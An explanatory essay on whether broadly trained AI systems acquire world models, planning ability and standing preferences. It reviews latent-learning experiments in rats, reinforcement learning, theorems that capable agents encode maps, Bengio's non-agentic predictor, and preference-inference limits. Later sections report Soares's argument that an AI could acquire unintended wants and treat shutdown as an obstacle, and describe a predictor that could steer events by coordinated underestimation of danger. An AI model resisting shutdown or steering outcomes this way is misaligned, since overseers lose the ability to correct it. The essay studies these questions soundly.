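# Whether planning and preferences emerge in models trained heavily on broad data

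## What it means to memorise, to hold a map, to plan and to prefer

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. A training program tunes these numbers on many examples, such as web text, computer code, recorded games and video from robots. Researchers disagree about what a network contains after training. It may have stored the examples, or something close to them, and retrieve the nearest match for each new case. Or it may have learned how the things in the examples work, which would let it handle cases unlike any in its training. A network with that knowledge may or may not use it to plan. A system that plans may do so for any goal it is given, or it may also come to favour some outcomes whatever the task.

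A system can have one of these capacities without having the others. A printed road atlas contains a map but does not plan. A car's navigation program plans a route to any address the driver enters, but it does not prefer one destination to another. These capacities occur together in people, which makes it easy to take evidence for one as evidence for all.

### Five rooms in a ring

An agent (any system that takes actions) starts in room A of a ring of five rooms, A–B–C–D–E and back to A, with a door between neighbours. There is food in C. To reach it, the agent needs only a table with two entries: from A go to B, and from B go to C. This is memorisation, which means storing the answers to training examples without a rule that covers new cases. The table is also a policy, which is any rule, explicit or learned, that maps a situation to an action. A policy can be a short table or a long computation,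 and an observer who watches only the trip from A to C cannot tell which one the agent is using.

An agent with a list of the five doors can predict which room lies behind a door before opening it. That is enough for a world model, or map, which is information inside a system that allows a prediction of the state of its environment or the result of an action there. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, proposed by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that orders models by the questions each can answer. A look-up table ranks lowest. A chart of the solar system can show which planet is nearest the Sun, but predicting where Mercury and Earth will be relative to each other tomorrow requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets. Working out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity.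 A study that finds the current position of a game inside a network has therefore found a more limited world model than a study that finds the consequences of a move.

Planning is choosing actions by working out which states they lead to and how well those states meet a goal. In the ring, an agent that plans would trace both routes from A to the goal, count two doors through B and three through E, and go to B. An agent that can list every door correctly when asked, but goes from A to B out of habit, has a map but does not plan with it.

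Small changes to the rooms separate these systems:

- *New start.* Put the agent in E. The two-entry table has nothing for E, while an agent that plans on its map goes E–D–C.
- *Blocked route.* Close the door between B and C. The table sends the agent to B and into a shut door. With the map, and the news that the door is shut, it goes A–E–D–C.
- *Changed goal.* Move the food to D. The table leads to an empty room, and the planner goes A–E–D.

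A table with 120 entries would pass every test on the list, because there are 20 pairs of different start and goal rooms and six possible door conditions if at most one door is shut. A pass is therefore evidence of more than memorisation only if the situation was absent from training. This is often hard to establish for a model trained on much of the public web.

None of these tests shows what the agent prefers. The food in C or D is a supplied goal, which is a target that a prompt, an instruction or a designer's setting gives a system for one task. A standing preference is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others that persists across tasks and that nobody supplied for the task at hand. To look for one, we could put a red lamp in B and a blue lamp in E, each one door from A, and tell the agent to fetch a lamp. If it returns with the red lamp every time, that could be a leftover habit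 of going from A to B, so we would then swap the lamps. An agent following the habit would now fetch the blue lamp, while an agent that prefers red would go to E. If the agent goes to E and also picks the red chair and the red box when sent for a chair or a box, and no instruction mentions colour, it meets the definition, whether or not it feels anything about red.

### Rats that learned a maze before it paid

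The distinction between learning a map and having a reward that puts it to use goes back to experiments on rats. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best known of these in 1930, a year after H. C. Blodgett reported a similar one. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze of fourteen T-shaped units, one trial a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11. In Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the unrewarded days, which psychologists call latent learning, but had no use for it until there was food to reach.

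An animal's goal can also change with its internal state. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. When experimenters later deprived both groups of salt, the sodium group pressed more eagerly, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. These rats had learned about the salt before they needed it.

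The rat evidence is good, but textbooks have overstated it. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. Among the persistent errors he found were the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, and that a map in the head is the only explanation. Release from the maze at the end of a run, for instance, might itself be a reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that the design of the unrewarded exposure significantly affects how rats learn once rewards arrive. The evidence from the rat version of the blocked-route test is weaker. Tolman and two colleagues reported in 1946 that rats took a shortcut to the goal when they found the familiar path closed, but Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence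 for cognitive maps*, points out that several later studies failed to replicate the result.

Later work on animals tightened the criteria. Dolan and Dayan call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. Experimenters usually test this by training an animal to work for a food, making the food unpalatable, and then watching whether the animal keeps working while no food arrives. If it works less, its behaviour is goal-directed rather than habitual. Long training makes habit more likely, especially when it involves a single action with a single outcome, and Dolan and Dayan report the same shift in people. More practice can therefore move behaviour away from planning, at least when the practice is narrow.

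### How language models and reinforcement learners train

A language model learns in two stages. In the first, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the network to raise the probability, p, of the token that really came next, which means lowering the average of −log p over a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a letter from a homesick sailor, the continuation will probably include a wish to go home, which belongs to the sailor. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent. They train it on examples of instructions with good responses, on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better, and on rewards for results that a program can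 check, such as code that passes its tests. A preference in the finished assistant could come from either stage.

Reinforcement learning, which supplies part of post-training and most of the training of game-playing programs, works by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The function that scores states or actions in this way is the reward function; researchers also use the term for a function that describes what an agent pursues. The agent's objective, as Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the largest total reward over the long run, and most of the methods in their textbook estimate the value of each state, meaning the reward the agent can expect to collect from there on. One of their rules for updating these values is simple enough to work by hand:

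V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

S is the room the agent has just left, S′ is the room it has entered, and α is a fraction that sets the pace of learning. In the ring, the value of C is fixed at 1 because the food is there, the other rooms start at 0, and α is one half. If the agent happens to wander from A to B to C, B rises to 0.5 and A stays at 0. After a second such trip, B is at 0.75 and A is at 0.25, as value spreads backwards from the food. An agent that always enters the neighbouring room with the higher value will now go from A to B, although no update used the value of a room more than one door ahead.

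Sutton and Barto describe a noughts-and-crosses program that learns to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, with no model of the opponent and no search through future positions. They call a method model-free if it works without a model of the environment, and model-based if it uses one to plan. Behaviour that looks far-sighted is thus weak evidence of planning, and the altered rooms are the better test. If the food moves to D, a model-free learner's old values for B and C stay high until repeated trips without food lower them.

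Some learners pass one of the altered-room tests and fail the other. One example is an agent that has wandered the ring at random and stored, for each room s, how often it tends to visit every other room s′ soon afterwards. This store, M(s, s′), is called a successor representation. The value of room s is the sum over s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′), where R is the reward in each room. If the food moves to D, only R needs to change. E then has a higher value than B, because visits to D follow more often from E, and the agent correctly leaves A for E. But if the door between B and C closes, M still lists C as close to B, so the agent walks to the shut door. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of such learners, compares this pattern with experiments on people. The participants coped with both kinds of change but did significantly better when only the rewards had changed, which suggests that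 they combined planning with a stored summary of this sort. A system that passes the changed-goal test may therefore not be planning, and the blocked-route test is harder to pass without planning.

### From broad training to preferences

Broad training can give a system preferences of its own through planning only if the training produces a map, the map leads to planning, and planning leads to standing preferences.

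One argument for linking broad training to a map is that a general rule can be much smaller than a table of answers. A table that covers every start, every goal and at most one shut door in a ring of n rooms needs n³ − n entries. For fifty rooms that makes 124,950, whereas a map needs only a list of fifty doors and one search procedure. With enough variety in the training data, the general rule should become easier to learn than the table. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, holds that this happens in language models, since text is a "projection of the world" and predicting it well requires learning about the world. Others, among them the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from a huge store of training data. A network can also learn something between memorised answers and a map. Mitchell describes one that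 tended to class skin lesions as malignant when a ruler appeared in the photograph, because the training pictures with rulers were more often of malignant lesions. This rule is more than memorisation because it applies to new photographs, but it contains no information about skin.

A network may also hold a map without using it. *Latent learning* (2025), named after the ability shown in the rat experiments, argues that networks often cannot use information from their training for a task other than the one they were learning at the time. It calls this a fundamental gap between natural and artificial intelligence. Its experiments included simple reversals of stated facts and mazes modelled on the animal studies, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters gave the model the relevant past experience again. The paper does not claim that networks never generalise beyond their training, but its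 results suggest that finding information inside a network does not show that the network can plan with it.

The link from planning to standing preferences is the most contested of the three. A planner can be built without standing preferences. *Endotaxis*, a proposed algorithm for animal navigation, learns the layout of its surroundings during a random walk without any reward. It stores the goal in a separate set of connections, which a single reward is enough to set, and the agent can then find its way there. The car's navigation program also keeps its map and goal separate. The two may not stay separate in a network that nobody designed part by part, and researchers dispute whether skill at long tasks already implies wanting something. Choices alone can be misleading evidence of standing preferences. If a system chooses consistently enough, an observer can describe its choices with what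 economists call a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A navigation program that received the same address every morning would also yield a utility function, but that function would stop fitting its choices once somebody typed in a different address.

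## Proofs that a capable agent must encode a map of its environment

A proof could show that any system with a certain competence must contain a map, whatever its design and training, which would be more general than finding a map inside one particular network by experiment. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often cite it for the claim that every good regulator (anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat) must have a model of that system.

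Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, read the theorem more narrowly. They say it shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible takes a fixed action in each state. Conant and Ashby interpret this assignment of actions to states as the model. But the action can be the same in every state. For example, a dam-keeper might hold the water downstream perfectly level by always leaving the gate shut, and nobody could learn anything about the river from that rule.

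### An agent that takes orders

Richens and colleagues close this gap by requiring the agent to be competent at many goals instead of one. Their environment has a finite set of states, at least two actions, and a probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. It has no reward function, so no state is marked as better than another. Every state must be reachable from every other, the probabilities must stay fixed over time, and the agent must see which state it is in. The ring of five rooms fits this description, even if the door from A to B sticks, so that a push gets the agent through 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves it in A. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of every such probability with a limited error, so knowing which room the agent is in would not be enough.

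The simplest goals require certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n of these sub-goals in a fixed order, where n is the goal's depth. Goals can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a series of set steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

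The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The theorem assumes only that its failure rate, relative to the best possible agent, is at most δ for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture, its training or the coherence of its beliefs. It differs from older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, in requiring the agent to succeed in its actual environment. Those theorems attribute beliefs and a utility function to an agent because its choices are consistent. They can attribute beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not match anything real.

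### Reading probabilities from either-or choices

The proof relies on giving the agent bets. To find out how reliable the door from A to B is, an outsider could set a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can step clockwise first and then get through the door at most k times in ten pushes, or step anticlockwise first and then get through more than k times. The agent returns to A after each push. The first step only records the agent's choice. Since the agent has no influence over the door, it can improve its chances only by picking the likelier option at the start.

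With a door that opens 70 per cent of the time, the chance of at most six successes in ten is about 35 per cent, and the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore steps anticlockwise for every k up to 6 and clockwise from k = 7. The outsider repeats the query for each k, watches only the first step, sees the switch at 7, and divides 7 by ten to get the door's chance of opening, 0.7. If the door opened 30 per cent of the time, the switch would come at 3.

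A less competent agent blurs the switch. With δ = 0.5 it may take the worse branch whenever that branch is at least half as likely as the better one, and the switch can then fall at 6, 7 or 8. More pushes sharpen the estimate, because the share of successes clusters more tightly around the true probability. They also make the goal deeper. Each push adds two sub-goals (reach A and push, then get through or fail to), and the opening step adds one. For any agent that meets the assumption, the error in the estimate P̂ satisfies

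|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with P = 0.5 the bound gives these values:

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

At depth 2 the bound rules out no estimates, since every value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true probability of 0.5. At depth 5,000 even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode the probability to within about 0.03. Task length therefore constrains the map's accuracy more than success rate does. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the bound allows the agent to treat the event as impossible.

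"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, so one cannot infer from the label that the agent lacks a map of its environment. This result implies that the policy of an agent trained by a model-free method would still contain such a map if the agent met the assumption.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, ten agents at each length, and queried them with a simpler set of bets that compared runs of successes with runs of failures. The agents violated the theorem's assumption because at every depth they failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The extraction still worked, and with queries up to depth 50 its average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Increasing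 the depth to 600 lowered the error for the 10,000-step agents only to 0.031, and most of what remained was probably error in the agents' own knowledge.

These agents planned with an explicit model that their designers had built in, although the extraction procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method works even when an agent's competence is uneven, but it does not test whether an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

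### Why agents that look one step ahead need no map

The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and a second theorem in the same paper shows why. An agent in A that is told to be in B at the next step will push the door to B whether the door opens 70 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. To do as well as possible at such immediate goals, an agent needs to know which action is best for each target, but not how likely that action is to work.

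The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with any transition probability from 0 to 1, and no procedure could narrow that range. An agent can therefore be perfect at every one-step goal without anyone being able to recover a map of the environment from its choices.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see

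The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires δ to be below one half. Exactly one of the two branches of a bet comes true, so an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the success rate of the best agent, even though the coin-tosser knows nothing about its environment. The error bound is also looser. With 25 pushes, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19, compared with 0.11 for an agent that does not randomise.

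The result for hidden states holds even if the agent walking the ring cannot tell which room it is in. If it wanders at random, it will eventually push the door from A to B ten times, and the number of successes will still depend on how often the door opens. The agent needs to know that probability to make its first choice, but after that it doesn't need to know where it is, and it could achieve the goal without being able to tell that it had. Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the true rooms, which the agent cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and all rooms looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the doors. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, since random wandering would no longer be optimal.

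Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals the agent must master. Bets with just two alternatives, such as five successes in a row or eight failures in a row, are enough to recover the probabilities when δ is below one half.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumption in a different way, replacing the worst-case failure rate with an average over many bets. This fits the experiment with 20 states better, since those agents did well on average but very badly on some goals. The guarantee is also weaker. It limits only the average error across transitions, so an agent with a good average may not encode some parts of its environment. The limit also includes a term that is proportional to the average failure rate and does not shrink with deeper goals.

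For hidden states, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. A plain bet on whether an event will happen reveals only whether the agent treats the event's probability as above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, the outsider must let the agent choose between the event and lotteries with various known odds. Nayebi also proves that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent whose memory treats them as the same must often lose at least one of the bets. An agent with a low failure rate must therefore distinguish the two histories in memory, though it may ignore distinctions on which no bet depends.

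When the best bet depends on conditions that change, the agent's memory must also track the current conditions. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions, which influence behaviour across many tasks. But these variables hold information about the environment, and they need not make the agent favour any outcome.

### When the environment changes, causes matter

A map of which events follow others may not show which events cause others. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. If the treatment lowers fever but doesn't affect infection, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together will miss infections. A doctor who knows that infection causes fever, and that the treatment acts on the fever, can adjust without seeing any new cases.

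Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, and receives a score for it. Someone then alters the process that generates the data, for instance by fixing a variable at some value, and tells the agent what has changed. If the agent still decides almost as well as possible after every such change to every variable, an outsider can reconstruct the causal relations from its decisions. The outsider mixes two changes in varying proportions and notes the proportion at which the best decision changes. For an optimal agent, the reconstruction is exact except in a few finely tuned environments. For an agent that falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these changes.

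Together, the two theorems imply that coping with changed environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. In the ward, for example, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which of two simultaneous symptoms causes the other, until somebody changes the environment by treating one of them.

The causal theorem excludes tasks in which the agent's decision changes the environment that its score depends on, and so excludes most of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to these tasks. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which, judging by its title, claims such an extension.

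### A policy can encode a map that the agent never consults

The theorems establish that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a map of the environment. Richens and colleagues state that this does not show that the agent uses the map, for planning or anything else.

In the ring, a move can start in any of five rooms, go in either of two directions and end in any of four other rooms, which gives 40 transition probabilities (the chance of staying put follows by subtraction). With 25 pushes per query, an agent could answer every bet in the proof using a table of 1,000 opening steps and a fixed routine for walking back to the room under test. Anyone could calculate the reliability of each door from this table, but the agent itself would calculate nothing and would have no answer to a goal outside the table.

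The theorem as stated requires much more than those 1,000 bets, because it covers every goal up to depth n. Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table soon becomes impractical. This is a good reason to suspect that a truly general agent plans, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why broadly trained models acquire abilities they were not trained for. Training on many tasks would make the policy encode a map of the environment, and the map would then support other tasks in the same environment. The theorem implies that the policy encodes a map if the tasks are of the right kind and the agent becomes good at them. Using the map for other tasks also requires a mechanism that can read it and plan with it, which a table of opening steps lacks.

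The result also does not bear on standing preferences. The agent in the theorem pursues whatever goal it is given, and the outsider must know that goal to interpret the agent's choices. Inferring an unknown goal from behaviour is a separate problem that requires starting with a map of the environment.

### What this implies for a text predictor

Unlike the agents in the 2025 theorem, a base model receives no goals, and during training its output does not affect the text that comes next. Its output is also itself a prediction, so a good base model contains a map of text almost by definition. The harder question is whether it must contain a map of the world that the text describes.

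Cifuentes's blindfold example suggests caution, because a text predictor's target consists entirely of observations. Two different worlds that would produce the same text call for the same predictor, so even perfect prediction could not show which of them the model had learned. When a difference between worlds does affect the text, Nayebi's reasoning about memory applies. For example, two chess games can end with the same move but leave different positions on the board. A network that reaches the same internal state after reading both must give the same forecast for both, and will do badly on at least one if the likely replies differ. Accurate prediction therefore requires the network to distinguish the two games, but not to represent a board.

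Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closest to covering models trained on broad data, since it applies to prediction tasks. Text from many places and periods reflects many changes in the processes behind it, such as new treatments, laws and prices. A predictor that stayed accurate through all of them would need causal knowledge, and this is probably the best theoretical reason to expect such knowledge from broad training. But the theorem requires near-optimal predictions after a very large set of changes, and a low average error on ordinary text does not establish that. Also, if the training text is equally compatible with two causal explanations, the model cannot learn from that text which one is true, however much it trains on it.

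Post-training brings a language model closer to the 2025 setting, because a prompt now supplies a goal and the model acts over many steps. If it reliably completed long chains of sub-goals on a company's computer system, its choices would encode how that system responds to the actions those goals test. Those choices would imply nothing about systems on which it fails. Cifuentes's version, which sets a stricter limit on failure, also covers a model that usually chooses its words by random sampling.

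An agent may have an accurate map of its environment and still fail at long goals because it plans badly, and then its choices might not reveal the map. Richens and colleagues note that a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations, could still find it. Researchers have used probes this way on networks trained on game moves and routes.

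## Arguments and proofs on separating planning from preferences

The agent in Richens and colleagues' theorem takes its goals from outside. Whether real systems could work the same way depends on three questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether planning without standing preferences is possible, and there are good arguments that it is. The second is whether an observer could recognise it from behaviour, and there is a proof that they could not without further assumptions. The third is whether training would produce it, which is still in dispute.

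### Intelligence in the service of any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, and a final goal as one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, an extremely intelligent agent could devote itself to counting grains of sand on an island or calculating digits of pi. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

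Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent need not discover what is worth wanting and change its goals to match. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support this conclusion, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He needs only the possibility that an agent's existing desires override whatever its moral beliefs would motivate, or that an excellent planner lacks the faculty for grasping moral facts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about pain in the normal way except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

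In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physically possible machines.

Bostrom does not quite claim that a planner could have no final goal, because every agent he describes has one. But if the same search can serve any goal, a designer can leave the goal blank for a user to fill in, as in car navigation programs. His thesis also does not cover what training produces, and he notes that a combination of intelligence and goal may be logically possible but not easy to build.

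### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another approach is to build a system that makes predictions but does not choose actions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed such a design, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, bases its work on the principle that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of the design's central component, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

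Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. In the data for their Scientist AI, a homesick sailor's letter would become a record that its author wrote, on a certain date, that he wanted to go home. The predictor would have to explain that record. Only direct measurements, calculations, proofs and hypotheses to be assessed would appear as plain statements about the world. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not supply an algorithm.

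The arguments also require that the effects of a published prediction never influence training, because a prediction can change what it predicts. Every update must depend only on a fixed body of data and the predictor's starting assumptions. Suppose that forecasting a bank's failure makes depositors withdraw their money, so that the bank fails 10 per cent of the time after a 10 per cent forecast and 99 per cent of the time after a 99 per cent forecast. Both forecasts are well calibrated, but under the −log p score used to train language models, the average penalty is about 0.33 for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.06 for the 99 per cent forecast. A training program that scored published forecasts against later events would therefore push the predictor towards ruining the bank, although nobody had given it that goal, whereas training on fixed data would not.

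Bengio and colleagues then argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To steer events towards serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took twenty independent errors, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all twenty would be one in 10²⁰. But errors in a neural network are often correlated, because one internal change can shift many answers. The paper's theorem therefore needs assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are at the start. It also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

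The main objection is that a predictor without goals can still be part of a system that has them. In the ring of five rooms, a short program could query the predictor for the probability that the agent reaches the food through each door, choose the door with the higher probability, and repeat this in the next room. The program and the predictor together would plan and pursue food. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any goal to be written in code that people can read and change, and they would use the predictor to estimate the harm from each proposed action and block actions whose estimated harm exceeds a set threshold. But their guarantee covers only the predictor. LawZero says the argument does not by itself establish the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor, which its researchers are now developing.

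### Three agents that behave identically

Suppose someone has built a planner with no standing preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why an outsider who can watch everything it does still cannot be sure that it has none. The paper is about inferring people's preferences from their actions, but the mathematics applies to any agent. It divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, meaning any procedure, rational or not, that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The outsider knows the policy π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

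Consider an agent in the ring that always takes the shorter way to C. Let R give 1 for reaching C, and let each move after the first multiply the value of that reward by 0.9. From A, the route through B takes two moves and is worth 0.9, and the route through E takes three and is worth 0.81. At least three different agents make the same choice:

| Agent | Score for going to B | Score for going to E | How it chooses | Move from A |
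|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 0.9 | 0.81 | Higher score | B |
| Minimiser of −R | −0.9 | −0.81 | Lower score | B |
| Goal-free rule | 0 | 0 | Looks up the entry for A | B |

More tests would not separate the maximiser of R, the minimiser of −R and the goal-free rule. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. The goal-free rule could be a table with enough entries to cover closed doors and moved food. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and return that policy. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because a lift to C benefits the maximiser of R but takes the minimiser of −R to the worst place for it.

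When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward in any correct pair produces the policy, so no correct pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra instructions turn a description of the policy into a goal-free pair, so that pair is about as simple as a correct pair can be. Changing a maximiser of R into a minimiser of −R also takes only a few instructions. Choosing the simplest pair therefore cannot distinguish a goal-free agent, a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R.

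This also holds in a large environment. In a ring of a million rooms, the program "take the shorter way to C" is much shorter than a table with a million entries, which seems to favour a planner with a goal. But the outsider can treat that whole program, including its target, as the planner and set the reward to zero. The program does contain a search, but its behaviour doesn't determine which part of it, if any, to call the goal.

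Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for people, the realistic pair is more complicated than these artificial ones because it must include details of human biases, such as why an irrelevant number distorts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results on simplicity also depend on measuring program length in a reasonable computer language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program.

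### What inspection and assumptions can add

An experimenter with access to the agent's internals can alter them and observe the effect on its behaviour. If the experimenter finds where the agent stores its scores for rooms, and writes 1 for D and 0 for the others, the maximiser will go to D, the minimiser will avoid D, and the agent with the goal-free rule will still go to C. Researchers have changed the goals of game-playing agents by intervening on their networks in broadly this way. The test works only if the system stores its goal separately from its planning and the experimenter finds the right place. A trained network might spread the goal over the same connections that do the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour alone, so it does not rule out success by this method.

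Assumptions about how an agent chooses can also narrow the possibilities. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and compares two short records of its movements. In one, the robot takes a single step left. In the other, it takes two steps closer to the treasure. Someone who mistakenly believes that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge may prefer the single step. A method that ignores this belief could infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

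Marklund and Van Roy instead score each record by the reward collected so far plus V, the person's estimate of the reward still to come. They prove that, under two axioms, a reward function and a V that together fit the person's choices will separate goals from beliefs, even if the beliefs are false. One axiom, that the person chooses the record whose imagined continuation they prefer, excludes the minimiser of −R by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They suggest that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes. Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models also requires such assumptions.

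### Whether success at long tasks is already wanting

Even if planning and preferences can exist separately, training might produce them together. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2023 that the ability to complete long tasks and the tendency to want things are more or less the same fact. He counts a system as wanting an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whether or not it feels anything. In an example he adapts from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, an ordinary blender does not want to blend apples, but one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in would.

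Soares argues that long tasks in the real world involve surprises. A system that moved on to a new target after each setback would not finish a large engineering project, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Preparing for every surprise in advance is impractical, since a plan for twenty experiments with three possible results each would have about 3.5 billion branches. It is much easier to build a system that looks at each result and then works out what to do next.

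He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. In the same way, an AI system might acquire a mixture of wants that happened to accompany success in training, and it would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that training a system to succeed at hard tasks will lead it to act as though it wants things, probably not the things its developers intended.

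The argument about obstacles shows only that a system must keep the same goal throughout a task, and a supplied goal would be enough for that. Standing preferences must persist when the task changes, and Soares argues for them mainly by comparison with evolution. That comparison is suggestive, but human evolution did not involve giving people instructions or training them to follow new ones.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the related objection that a system may be very good at finding the action that produces the most X without wanting X. He proposed asking the same system for the action that produces the most Y. If it does this equally well, it has a general skill at relating actions to results, and its user can redirect it by changing the prompt. Christiano accepted that one could call this wanting, but pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend on wants that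 people cannot control or test. In his view, Soares switches from the harmless meaning of "wanting" to the dangerous one without justifying the change.

Defenders of Soares answered that his argument addressed only whether a system wants things, not whether people can control what it wants. They also noted that a person can explain how to do something terrible without wanting to do it, but still has some reason for answering. A system that can answer any hard question might also have its own reason, which might not be a wish to answer questions. Christiano's side can reply that planning may be a routine that a system runs on request, without any larger aim.

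Christiano did not deny that more capable systems are likely to want things, but he disagreed with Soares about why. He expected a system that earns high reward in many different situations to want reward itself, or something that regularly accompanies it. He attributed such wants more to reward training across many situations than to skill at long tasks.

### Where the agent begins and ends

Part of the dispute depends on what counts as the agent. Developers often put a language model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result back to it. The combined system keeps returning to its target when something goes wrong, so it wants the target in Soares's sense. The model inside may only be answering questions about what to do next, and would answer just as well for a different target. Similarly, a company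 can pursue a ten-year plan through employees who care only about this week's assignment.

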